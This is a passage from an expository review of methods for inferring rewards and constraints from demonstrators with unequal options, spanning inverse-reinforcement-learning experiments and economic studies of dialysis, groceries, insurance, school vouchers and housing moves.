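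However, the active learner that needed only 20 demonstrations skipped the warm-up, and the theorem about the method's performance doesn't cover that version. With a warm-up that used a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. A shorter warm-up would probably be enough for these mazes, but until someone proves that, users have to choose between the guarantee and the full reduction in demonstrations.

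The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are informative because a simulated expert who can't reach a goal moves completely at random, which shows that she is indifferent between all the other squares. Bea's blocked steps in the corridor were similarly useful because they removed the destination from the comparison.

But this result depends heavily on the choice formula. A person who couldn't reach any goal in a maze would probably sit down. Suppose she waits 90 percent of the time and makes each of the four moves 2.5 percent of the time. With $\lambda=1$, an analyst whose model includes a penalty for moving would infer that waiting is better than moving by $\log(0.9/0.025)=3.6$, while the best goal in these mazes is worth at most 1. The mazes that are most informative with simulated experts could therefore mislead the analyst most when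 the demonstrators are people.

Villin and colleagues also ran experiments on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and 100 demonstrations in total. In an evenly varied set, all ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while an unevenly varied set had some near duplicates and some unusual environments. After training, they tested each method on 1,000 new environments and recorded its largest loss.

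| How the learner used its 100 demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative environment, without warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Chose the most informative environment, after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Went through the ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Learned a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied the expert's behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

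In the evenly varied set, going through the environments in turn reduced the loss to about a sixth of what it was with one environment, and choosing them carefully added little. In the unevenly varied set, choosing carefully after a warm-up reduced the loss by another 30 percent. The learner then concentrated on environments typical of the set and on the single most unusual one. With ten equivalent environments, the choice made no difference.

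In the last two rows, learning a reward from a single environment gave worse results than copying the expert. In these experiments, a learned reward carried over to new situations better than a copied policy only when it came from several environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. A likely reason is that data from one environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping.

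### Different goals under one constraint

Lindner and colleagues compared two ways to try to infer the rules shared by people who pursue different goals. The first infers a reward for each person and averages the rewards. The second, their own, permits only mixtures of what the demonstrators did. They used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal squares and 10 squares that nobody may visit too often.

One baseline averages the inferred rewards and adds the average to the reward for the new task. Another splits each inferred reward into a personal part and a shared penalty. A third receives each demonstrator's true reward and has to infer only the shared penalty. In experiments with 100 random seeds, none of the three learned to respect the limits, while the method of Lindner and colleagues consistently did. The baselines used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but a version that assumes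 perfect maximisers gave similar results, so the failure does not depend on that model of noise.

The example of Gita and her neighbour, who may each spend at most 0.89 dollars a trip on average, shows why averaging fails. Gita's apparent reward is $-1$ for the train and 0 for the bus and walking. Her neighbour loves walking, so her apparent rewards are $-1$, 0 and 1 in the same order. The average is $-1$, 0 and 0.5. Suppose a third person with the same limit values the train at 4, the bus at 2 and walking at 0. Adding the average to his values gives 3, 2 and 0.5, so the analyst predicts that he will take the train 69 percent of the time and spend 2.32 dollars a trip, more than two and a half times his limit. The penalty on the train is too small for someone who wants the train this much. The average also includes the neighbour's love of walking, which is unrelated to the limit.

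The third baseline is given everyone's true reward, so it avoids this mixing of tastes and limits. It still fails, as expected from the theorem that a single penalty that fits everyone may not exist.

Lindner and colleagues also tested an idealised imitator that remembers every demonstrated policy and uses whichever one is best for the new task. It did exactly as well as their own method when the environment stayed the same. When they changed the dynamics so that moves that had gone wrong 20 percent of the time always succeeded, the imitator exceeded the limits. The limits apply to how often someone visits a square, and the same policy can lead to more visits when moves are more reliable.

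Lindner and colleagues' second set of experiments uses a driving simulator. The learner sees cars turn left and right at a junction and then has to drive straight on. With their method and about 200 demonstrations, the learner drove safely and well. The baseline usually avoided crashes, which reduce the reward anyway, but it exceeded speed limits and drove too close to other cars. It broke the rules much more often on the new task than on familiar ones, probably because the penalty it had learned was no longer the right size.

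When the better method's software found no acceptable plan, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there, which was safe but earned no reward. This tended to happen when the safe set was small, so some of the method's safety with few demonstrations comes from not driving. Stopping may be the right response for a robot, but comparing violations alone makes the method look better than it is.

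### Recovering walls from ten tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the reward for each task. Their simulations use a four-legged robot, the "ant", which earns a reward for moving forward. In one experiment it must not exceed a speed of 0.75, and in another it must stay on one side of a diagonal line. In both cases, the method learned the constraint from a single task and came close to the true value. They had made the problem easier by considering only constraints linear in the robot's speed or position. When they added random noise to the expert's movements, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but it still found behaviour that was as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

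In a harder experiment, the ant is in a maze and can walk through the walls, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The ten tasks have starting points on the left and goals on the right, and the expert avoids the walls in all of them. The constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten, by averaging or by taking the maximum, didn't work either. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

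Combining separate constraints fails because it can make an open square look like a wall. Suppose each of the ten constraints forbids every square that its own expert didn't use. If an open square lies on only one expert's route, nine constraints forbid it, while all ten forbid a real wall. The average is 0.9 for the open square and 1 for the wall, which are hard to tell apart if the estimates are noisy, and the maximum is 1 for both. When the method learns from all ten tasks at once, a single expert's visit is enough to show that a square is open to everyone.

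These results come from three repetitions of each experiment. The design is also somewhat circular, because Kim, Swamy and colleagues created the experts by running a constrained learning algorithm with the true constraint, and their method runs the same kind of algorithm with each constraint it considers. Any peculiarity of the algorithm affects both the experts and the method, so the method won't infer a constraint from it. With human demonstrators, the method could infer a wall on the left from a habit the algorithm doesn't have, such as keeping to the right in an empty corridor.

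### Mixed groups without labels

In those experiments, the analyst knows who produced each demonstration and, in the maze, what each expert was trying to do. The method of Shah and colleagues needs neither piece of information. It infers latent types with different tastes and squares forbidden to everyone, although the analyst has to choose the number of types in advance. It uses expectation-maximisation to assign paths to types and fit each type's reward weights. In each round, it also forbids unvisited squares one at a time, until the log-likelihood rises by less than a set threshold.

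In their test with 20 paths, the method forbade some harmless squares as well as the water. A calculation shows how such mistakes arise. If the model predicts that a path will cross a square with probability $p$, then forbidding the square raises the log-likelihood of $N$ paths that avoid it by

$$N\log\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Twenty paths give an increase of 13.9 for a square with $p=0.5$ and 2.1 for one with $p=0.1$. Only the first square would be marked as forbidden with a threshold of 5, but both would be with a threshold of 1. All 20 paths would miss an open square with $p=0.1$ by chance 12 percent of the time, so a low threshold on a grid with many such squares will cause several open squares to be marked as forbidden.

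More paths help if chance is the only problem, because someone will eventually cross an open square, but they make things worse if the model overestimates how attractive the square is. Suppose everyone avoids the square because it is on a steep slope, which the model's four types of terrain don't record. With 200 paths, the increase is 21, and even a threshold of 5 no longer prevents the mistake. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated walkers cared only about terrain and a short route.

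Assuming that all demonstrators share a constraint matters even more when people have unequal options. Suppose everyone likes walking on grass, but half of the demonstrators use wheelchairs and can't cross it. Because some people have walked on the grass, the method cannot infer that it is off limits to anyone. It can explain the wheelchair users' detours only by adding a second type that dislikes grass, which is the same mistake as in naive pooling.

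*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite assumption. Its method is given the reward and infers a separate constraint for each type of demonstrator from unlabelled demonstrations. It could therefore detect that only some people can cross the grass, if the analyst already knows how much people like it.

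That design comes closest to the case of shared tastes and different unknown constraints, but it doesn't require the method to learn the tastes. The other designs avoid the problem either by giving the learner the effects of each expert's actions (Rolland et al., Schlaginhaufen et al., Villin et al.) or by having all demonstrators face the same constraint (Lindner et al., Kim et al., Shah et al.).

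A researcher could easily build a direct test from the commuting example by simulating Fay and Gita, who share tastes but have different spending limits, and hiding the fares, the limits and the reward from the learner. Their behaviour only narrows the reward to a line, so a method that returns a single reward must use some additional rule to select it, and the researcher could find out what that rule is. The researcher could then add Iris, who has no spending limit, and check whether the method uses her behaviour when given the information that she is unconstrained.

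### Demonstrators who can do more than the learner

Robotics has a practical version of the problem of unequal ability. Suppose a laboratory has recorded an arm with seven joints putting books on a shelf, and then buys a cheaper arm with three joints. Some of the recorded movements go over the books already on the shelf, and the new arm can follow them. Others go around the books, which it can't do, and if it tries, it may knock them over. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, propose giving less weight to the demonstrations that the new robot can't follow. (This is a different Cao from the one who proved the identification theorem.)

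Their method ignores the demonstrators' actions, since a different body may not have the same actions, and looks only at the sequence of states. It trains the new robot to follow each recorded path as closely as its own body allows. For a path $\xi$, let $D(\xi)$ be the discounted sum of the distances between where the robot is at each step and where the demonstrator was. If $D_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum among all the demonstrations, the feasibility score is

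$$w(\xi)=\exp\Big(-\frac{D(\xi)-D_{\min}}{\tau}\Big).$$

The path that the robot follows best gets a score of 1, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls for the other paths. An ordinary imitation algorithm then learns from the demonstrations, sampling parts of high-scoring paths more often. The robot needs access only to its own environment, so nobody has to know how the demonstrators' bodies work.

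Cao, Hao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots and a real robot arm. In the simulations, the demonstrators differed from the learner in the range of motion of a swimmer's joints, the friction under a walker's feet, the strength of a runner's joints or the gravity acting on a hopper. They report that the method earned higher returns than earlier methods, some of which try to follow every demonstration.

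These experiments measure how well the robot performs, not whether anyone could learn the demonstrators' preferences from the reweighted data. In the commuting example, the estimated preferences would be wrong. Suppose the demonstrators can take a train and the learner can't. Out of 100 trips, the demonstrators make 66.5 by train, 24.5 by bus and 9 on foot. If the train trips are a distance of 3 further from anything the learner can do than the other trips are, and $\tau=1$, each train trip counts for $e^{-3}=0.05$ of a trip. The reweighted data then contain only 3.3 train trips, and an analyst who fits a reward to them finds that the train is worth $\log(3.3/24.5)=-2$ relative to the bus, when the true difference is $+1$.

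The logit formula explains the gap of 3. An option's share is proportional to $e^u$, and multiplying $e^u$ by the score gives $e^{u-(D-D_{\min})/\tau}$. Reweighting is therefore equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the utility of every option the learner finds difficult. The comparison between bus and walking remains correct, because the learner can do both. But the analyst attributes the learner's limitations to the demonstrators' tastes, and if the learner later gets access to a train, it will take the bus if it follows the inferred reward.

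Reweighting can also discard evidence about where people were going. Suppose nine people out of ten climb the stairs to a library and the tenth goes up a ramp to a café. A robot on wheels can't follow the nine, so reweighting gives their paths scores close to zero and the robot learns to go to the café. An analyst who modelled people's ability to climb stairs would use all ten paths. If both trips were equally easy for the ten people, she would conclude that the library is worth $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more than the café. With that reward, the robot could plan a route to the library by lift, even though none of the ten people took it.

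Cao, Hao and colleagues give each path a single score, so reaching the library counts for as little as climbing the stairs. They do this because a robot that falls behind at one step will usually be further away at the next, so scoring each step separately would unfairly penalise the later ones. They also assume that the useful demonstrations are enough to learn the best policy. This is true of the bookshelf, where some of the recorded movements suit the new arm, but not of the library.

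If an analyst knows little about the demonstrators' abilities and just needs a movement that the robot can perform, it is sensible to give less weight to demonstrations the robot can't reproduce. But if she wants to know what people value, she should keep those demonstrations and model what each person could do, because only the choices of people who could take a train show how much anyone wants to take one.

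## Evidence from real choices: market data and randomised changes in access

With real people, there is no true reward to check an estimate against, but researchers can observe people whose options differ for reasons unrelated to their tastes. For example, a clinic may be full on the day a patient needs it, or a lottery may decide which families get help with school fees. Economists have used such differences to find out how much of people's behaviour reflects their options, and whether people with different options share tastes.

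### One reward for 110 million trips

The Google Maps model is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. It has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip in the data, and captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Rawat and Rust describe one route-preference function for all these travellers, and mention no adjustment for differences in the routes each of them can use. The road map accounts for some differences, because it shows which roads connect a given start and destination. But two drivers at the same junction may have different options, for example because one has no account for the toll road and the other drives a lorry too tall for the bridge ahead. If a model is fitted as though both could have taken every road, their detours will be attributed to a dislike of toll roads and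 low bridges.

The better route recommendations don't rule out this mistake, because a naively pooled model can predict current choices well, as it did in the town where half the people had no train. But it would give poor advice to a driver who has a toll account. The case is therefore evidence that pooling predicts the routes people take now at a very large scale, but not that it predicts what they would do with other options.

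### Clinics that turn patients away

Kidney dialysis is a good setting for separating patients' tastes from the options available to them. Patients typically need three sessions a week, each lasting three to four hours, so they care a great deal about the distance to the clinic. Price hardly matters, because Medicare, the US public insurer, covers most of the cost regardless of age. But clinics have limited numbers of machines and nurses, so they may turn patients away.

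Agarwal and Somaini studied more than 40,000 patients who began dialysis in California between 2015 and 2018, and about 550 clinics. The records include where each patient lived and which clinic treated her, but not which clinics refused her. They therefore relied on the two variables in their theorem: the patient's distance from each clinic and the clinic's caseload on the day she started treatment.

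Agarwal and Somaini measured a clinic's caseload as the number of patients above or below a target, which they estimated from the clinic's own trend. A simple count of patients would not work because expanding clinics have more patients and also admit more. Across several years, busier days at the same clinic seemed to go with slightly more admissions, but within the same year they went with fewer. Each patient above the target lengthens the time until the clinic takes its next new patient by about 1.6 percent. Patients also tend to travel further when the clinics near their homes are unusually full.

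Agarwal and Somaini address the objection that patients may simply dislike crowded clinics. They argue that patients choose a clinic for the long run, and that a clinic's excess caseload in one year barely predicts its excess caseload in the next (the correlation is 0.06). A patient who knows this has little reason to avoid a clinic because it is busy today. Clinics could also make patients wait instead of refusing them, but even a few days' delay can harm someone who needs dialysis.

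They then estimated patients' preferences twice, once with a model of admissions and once assuming that every clinic within 50 miles would admit everyone. They measured utility in miles of travel, relative to an outside option such as dialysis at home.

| Estimate, in miles | With admissions modelled | Everyone assumed admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a clinic owned by a chain | 5.3 | 2.4 |
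| Average value of other clinics | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Spread of personal tastes for particular clinics | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Spread of personal tastes for the outside option | 8.7 | 9.6 |

The model without admissions underestimates the appeal of clinics by the equivalent of about three miles of travel, because some patients who got the outside option had wanted a clinic. It also makes patients' tastes look more varied than they are. The bias formula and the simulated shoppers of Crawford and colleagues would lead us to expect both errors.

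The researchers also tried keeping the assumption that everyone is admitted and adding caseload to the utility function as something patients may dislike. The estimates in the table barely changed. This shortcut also gives wrong predictions about where patients go, because it treats refusal as a kind of dislike and so can't distinguish an independent clinic that becomes less attractive from one that admits fewer people. The clinic loses different patients in each case. In the full model, the two large chains, DaVita and Fresenius, usually gain a larger share of those patients when the clinic becomes less attractive than when it admits fewer people.

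According to the full model, a patient's first-choice clinic would accept her only 59.1 percent of the time. This number depends heavily on the bell curve assumed for admission decisions. The model attributes most refusals to unrecorded reasons, whose spread is equivalent to a difference of 37 patients in caseload. Actual caseloads typically differ from their target by only about four patients. A difference that size changes the chance of admission by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the data contain no days on which clinics had room for everyone, and the estimate for such a day comes from the assumed curve. The direction of the bias is safer to rely on, since it already shows in the longer journeys of patients who live near full clinics.

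The study also provides evidence on the assumption that access is unrelated to taste. Clinics favour some patients over others. Being enrolled in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, improves a patient's chance of being accepted as much as if the clinic had 27 fewer patients. After accounting for such recorded traits, the estimated correlation between how much a patient wants a clinic and how willing the clinic is to take her is −0.12. The assumption is therefore slightly wrong in this market, but not by enough to explain the differences in the table.

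### Hidden choice sets in cereal and insurance

The dialysis study needed a variable that changed people's options. Aguiar and Kashaev had no such variable, so they used repeated choices instead. They took three consecutive breakfast cereal purchases by each of 47,509 US households and sorted the products into five brands: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, the store's own brand and all others. Using the method described earlier, they estimated which sets of brands households in each of 34 markets were choosing from, then fitted a separate logit model to each group of households with the same set.

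About 40 percent of households considered all five brands, 15 percent considered all but Quaker, and 16 percent considered only one. Ignoring these differences gives a price coefficient of −16.1. The coefficient is −5.8 for households that considered all five brands, so the first estimate overstates their price sensitivity almost threefold. For households that considered all but Quaker, it is −56.5.

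The next table translates this into the percentage change in a brand's sales when its price rises by 1 percent, for the largest market.

| Brand | Everyone assumed to consider all five | Hidden sets allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Quaker | −2.40 | −0.70 |
| Store brand | −1.98 | −0.98 |
| Kellogg | −2.03 | −1.08 |
| General Mills | −2.34 | −1.39 |
| Others | −2.25 | −2.35 |

So for four of the five brands, a manufacturer who used the naive estimates would greatly overestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price.

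These results also provide a test of whether households share tastes. Households that consider all five brands buy Kellogg 35 percent of the time and the "other" brands 13 percent, odds of 2.6 to 1. Those that consider everything except Quaker buy Kellogg 11 percent of the time and the other brands 65 percent, odds of about 1 to 6. The odds differ by a factor of fifteen, whereas shared tastes and logit choice would make them equal. A model of these households therefore needs separate rewards for the two groups, as well as the correct feasible set in each household's likelihood.

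These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The markets average only about 1,400 households. In Aguiar and Kashaev's simulations with 2,000 households, their method found all five sets correctly in 29 percent of runs when the sets varied widely in size, and in 64 percent when no set had more than two brands. Their standard errors for the price coefficients don't account for this error. The sets also probably reflect attention and loyalty more than access, because most shops stock all five brands. A household that bought General Mills three times may have overlooked the other brands, or may just like General Mills.

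In car insurance, a hidden limit on people's options can change how afraid of risk they seem. A household that buys collision insurance chooses a deductible, the part of any repair bill that it will pay itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can choose a deductible of 250, 500 or 1,000 dollars, and it chooses 500. This costs it 60 dollars a year more than the 1,000-dollar deductible would. If it has a crash one year in twenty, the lower deductible saves it only 25 dollars a year on average. Paying 60 dollars to save 25 suggests a strong fear of risk.

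But the household may have ruled out the 1,000-dollar deductible because it couldn't find that much cash after a crash. It would then have been choosing only between the 500-dollar and 250-dollar deductibles. If the 250-dollar deductible would have cost another 40 dollars a year and saved 12.50 on average, the household turned down extra protection, which suggests that it does not fear risk very much.

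Barseghyan and colleagues found this pattern in actual deductible choices. Earlier studies that assumed households considered every deductible had often reported implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household chose from at least a minimum number of options. Under that assumption, a standard model with low risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households could be effectively indifferent to risk. The model fits the choices of more than three in four households only if they chose from a limited set of options, because some choices look suboptimal on the full list and demand does not always fall when the price rises.

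The three-in-four figure depends on expected utility theory, the standard model of risky choice. A different theory of how people weigh risks might explain the same choices even if every household chose from the full list, and much of the earlier literature took that approach. Deductible choices also don't show whether a household lacked cash, paid no attention, or never heard about an option from its agent. The difference matters for helping these households, because a loan would help only those who lack cash.

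### Richer and poorer shoppers

Grocery purchases provide the most direct test of whether people with unequal options share tastes. Richer US households buy healthier groceries than poorer ones and live near better shops. Of Americans in postcodes with a median income below $25,000, 55 percent have no supermarket in their postcode, compared with 24 percent of all Americans. Many policymakers have concluded that poorer households eat less healthily because they live in "food deserts", where healthy food is scarce or expensive. If they are right, and tastes are shared, giving everyone the same shops and prices should close most of the gap in diet.

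Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, estimate that giving the poorest quarter of households the products and prices available to the richest quarter would close about a tenth of the gap in how healthy their groceries are. They used purchase records from a panel of about 61,000 households a year and scored groceries with a version of the US government's Healthy Eating Index. The richest quarter scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest. The researchers then estimated a model of grocery demand for each income group and used it to simulate what the poorest quarter would buy with the richest quarter's options.

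To estimate demand, they needed prices that vary for reasons unrelated to local tastes. They used the fact that supermarket chains differ in which foods they can supply cheaply. If one chain can supply pizza cheaply and another apples, pizza will be cheap in cities where the first chain has most of the shops. This works as long as chains aren't cheapest for the foods their customers especially like. The researchers found no sign of that pattern, but they could check only for tastes that household traits predict.

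They also studied the effect of changes in access, using the 6,721 supermarkets that opened in the United States between 2004 and 2016. An opening within ten minutes' drive raised the health score of low-income households by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. The richest households have on average only 0.44 more supermarkets in their postcode than the poorest, so access to supermarkets can explain no more than about 1.5 percent of the gap between their health scores.

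The effect was small because the new supermarkets barely changed what people could buy. Americans make 90 percent of their shopping trips by car and travel 5.2 miles on average. Even households with no supermarket in their postcode buy 85 percent of their groceries at supermarkets. When a new one opened, they mostly switched to it from another supermarket. An analyst who treated the shops in each postcode as the feasible set would therefore have greatly overstated the difference in access.

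Moving house gives people new neighbours and local habits as well as a new nearest shop. Thousands of households in the panel moved, and their purchases shifted slightly towards those of their new area. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a household's surroundings explain at most 2 to 3 percent of the gap in the first few years after a move. People choose when and where to move, so this is not an experiment. Someone who moves to a healthier area may also be changing her habits for other reasons, which would make the estimated effect too large.

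### Budgets inside the demand estimate

The simulation gives poorer households the same products and prices as richer ones but leaves their incomes unchanged, so their options still differ. That they would still buy different food therefore doesn't refute the shared-tastes assumption.

The demand estimates contain the effect of those incomes. According to the model, the poorest quarter would pay 0.43 dollars per 1,000 calories to have the healthiest mix of nutrients instead of the least healthy, while the richest quarter would pay 1.14 dollars. What someone will pay for a healthy diet depends on how much she values the diet, $\beta$, and on how much she values another dollar to spend on something else, $\mu$:

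$$\text{willingness to pay}=\frac{\beta}{\mu}.$$

The two amounts differ by a factor of 2.65. The poorer households may care less about healthy food, or they may care just as much and have 2.65 times as much use for another dollar. The model estimates only the ratio for each income group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem arose with Fay and Gita, who wanted the same journeys but had different amounts to spend. The 90 percent that Allcott and colleagues attribute to demand therefore includes the effect of a tight budget as well as any difference in taste.

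Comparing several nutrients can help distinguish the two explanations. If only the value of a dollar differed, richer households would be willing to pay 2.65 times as much as poorer ones to get each component of the diet that people like and to avoid each one they dislike. Richer households value six of the eight healthy components more, including fruit, whole grains and green vegetables, and they have a weaker taste for salt and added sugar. These findings fit either explanation, and only the ratios for each component could decide between them.

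Other evidence suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Education statistically accounts for about 20 percent of the difference in estimated preferences between income groups, and knowledge about nutrition for another 14 percent. Someone who doesn't know that a food is unhealthy may want to stay well, like everyone else, and still choose differently. This counts as a difference in taste if the reward attaches to the food, as it does in a model of grocery demand, but not if it attaches to the food's consequences.

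### Tastes that reflect past access

The food study is also open to an objection that better data on present options can't resolve. A person who grew up where fresh vegetables were rare or expensive may never have learned to like or cook them. Her present tastes would then result from her past options, and a new supermarket wouldn't change them quickly.

Most households stay in the panel for only a few years, so Allcott and colleagues could observe only the early effects of a move. They cite Hut (2018), which found similarly small effects soon after a move but a stronger association with local eating habits in the long run. In their own data, even a trivial preference adapts slowly. When a household moves to a county where Coca-Cola's share of Coke and Pepsi purchases is 10 percentage points higher, its own Coke share rises by only 1.6 points. Both drinks are sold almost everywhere in the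 country, so present access can't explain the rest of the difference.

The objection does not undermine predictions for the near future, because people's current tastes determine how much they will buy from a supermarket that opens next year, wherever those tastes came from. It does limit what we can infer about people's values. The estimates describe what adults want after living with a particular set of options, not what the same people, or their children, would want after twenty years with better ones. People could even be born with the same tastes and have different ones by the age of forty.

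Local tastes may also affect what shops stock, since a chain has little reason to stock vegetables that nobody nearby buys. Data on who buys what and where at a single point in time would look much the same whichever way causation ran, so the study relied on shop openings and household moves.

### School vouchers allocated by lottery

A lottery removes the need to assume that people with different options have the same tastes. If chance decides who gets more options, winners and losers will have the same mix of tastes on average, however much individuals differ, so any difference between the two groups' behaviour comes from the options.

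*Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model* (Kamat and Norris, 2020) studies such a lottery in Washington, DC. Winners received a voucher worth up to 7,500 dollars towards tuition at a participating private school. The data show how many families choose each school at two sets of prices, with and without the voucher. The paper aims to estimate how much the voucher is worth to families, which also depends on the schools they would choose at prices in between.

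Enrolment at two prices is not enough to determine the average value of a school voucher. Suppose, in an invented example with a single school, that tuition is 6,000 dollars and the voucher covers all of it. Without the voucher 10 percent of families enrol, and with it 60 percent do. The average value of the voucher is the area under the demand curve between a price of zero and 6,000 dollars. If enrolment drops to 10 percent as soon as the school charges anything, the value is $0.1\times6{,}000=600$ dollars per family. If it stays at 60 percent until the price is almost 6,000 dollars, the value is $0.6\times6{,}000=3{,}600$ dollars. The lottery gives enrolment only at the two end prices, so the average value could be anywhere between these two amounts.

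Hidden limits on what families can pay make the shape of this curve especially uncertain. If most families have at most 1,000 dollars to spare, enrolment will fall sharply above that price, however much they like the school. Kamat and Norris do not model such limits explicitly, but they let utility depend in any way on the money a family has left after tuition, so it can drop suddenly when the family can no longer pay for necessities. The usual logit model does not allow such a drop, because each extra dollar of tuition lowers utility by the same amount.

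With this flexible model, Kamat and Norris find that the average benefit of the voucher exceeds its cost to the government by 213 to 5,088 dollars. Further restrictions on the shape of demand narrow the range to between 645 and 2,887 dollars. The logit models they tried gave benefits near the bottom of the flexible model's range. If the programme excluded schools charging 3,500 dollars or less, its costs could exceed its benefits.

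The lottery doesn't solve the problem of budgets, however. Kamat and Norris measure benefit by willingness to pay, and a family that can spare only 500 dollars can't be willing to pay much more than that, even if the school would change its child's life. A rich family with a mild preference could have a larger measured benefit. The estimate is suitable for comparing the voucher's benefit with its cost in dollars, but it would be a poor reward function for a machine meant to learn how much parents care about schools.

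Kamat and Norris also assume that the voucher affects choices only through price. A much larger programme might change which students schools admit, or how good the schools are, and the paper's results do not cover such changes.

### Help with finding a home

A randomised trial in the Seattle area, Creating Moves to Opportunity, changed a less tangible part of people's options, the help they had in finding a home. Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied low-income families with rent vouchers. Most families with such vouchers live in areas where children from poor homes tend to earn little as adults, although the vouchers could also pay for homes in "high-opportunity" areas, where children's prospects are better. The help given to the treatment group included information about neighbourhoods, introductions to landlords and some money for moving costs. About 53 percent of families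 who received this help moved to high-opportunity areas, compared with about 15 percent of families without it.

These numbers show how large the error from naive pooling can be with real people. An analyst who saw only the families without help, and assumed they could all have moved to a high-opportunity area, would estimate its utility relative to other areas as $\log(0.15/0.85)=-1.7$. He would conclude that most families prefer to live elsewhere. For the families with help, the same calculation gives $\log(0.53/0.47)=+0.1$, or a slight preference for high-opportunity areas.

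If the help removed every obstacle and changed nothing else, 53 percent of families would choose these areas when they can. Only $15/53$, or 28 percent, of the families without help could then have moved there, even though all of them had a voucher. If some obstacles remained, more than 53 percent of families wanted to move there, and fewer than 28 percent of those without help could.

The help may also have changed what families wanted. A counsellor who describes the schools in a neighbourhood gives information, but may also persuade. Some families without help may have been able to search on their own but decided it wasn't worth the effort. Choice data can't distinguish these families from those who couldn't search at all. For many purposes this doesn't matter, since the same help would overcome both problems, but it does matter for the analyst's reward function. If he treats the effort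 of searching as part of how much people like a neighbourhood, he will wrongly infer that they dislike the neighbourhood itself.

### Why food and housing differ

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Better access to healthy food hardly changed what poor households bought, while help with the housing search more than tripled moves to better areas.

The most important difference is how much each change added to people's options. Most households near a new supermarket were already driving to another one, so they gained only a shorter trip. Most of the families in Seattle gained options that they had lacked in practice. A supermarket opening reveals an unmet wish for vegetables only if distance was what stopped people from buying them. The food results therefore don't show that access rarely matters, nor do the housing results show that poor people's behaviour mostly reflects obstacles.

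The studies also measure different things. The tenth in the food study is a share of the gap between rich and poor. The housing trial compares poor families only with other poor families, so it does not show what share of the gap in neighbourhoods between rich and poor families the help would close. Nearly half of the families who received help still did not move to a high-opportunity area. Some may have faced obstacles that the help did not remove, and some may have preferred to stay near relatives or work. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the untreated families' choices do not accurately reflect their preferences, but weak evidence that rich and poor families have the same preferences.

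The two cases also differ financially. The families in Seattle already had a voucher towards the rent, so the trial removed other obstacles after their largest financial obstacle had been reduced. A new supermarket does not change a household's food budget. Habits probably also matter more for food, because people buy it every week for decades and learn to cook what they can get, whereas they seldom choose a neighbourhood.

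Allcott and colleagues found that households hardly changed the groceries they bought after moving. But they also cite results from an earlier randomised housing programme, Moving to Opportunity, which suggest that moving to a less poor neighbourhood reduces obesity. Time may explain this apparent conflict too, because body weight may respond to surroundings over a longer period than the few years for which Allcott and colleagues could follow a household. Body weight also depends on exercise, stress and restaurant meals, which grocery records don't include.

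A food experiment comparable to the housing trial would have to change whatever prevents poorer households from buying healthier food. It could, for example, subsidise healthy food. Allcott and colleagues predict that subsidies costing 11 billion dollars a year, about 15 percent of the budget of the main US food-assistance programme, would lead low-income households to buy groceries as healthy as those of high-income households. But a subsidy would not show why their groceries are less healthy now, because a low enough price could lead people to buy healthy food whether they had lacked money or had little interest in it. Giving households unrestricted cash by lottery for several years would be more informative. If poorer households have the same tastes as richer ones and less to spend, the winners' groceries should come to resemble those of richer households. If their tastes differ, they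 should spend most of the extra money on other things.
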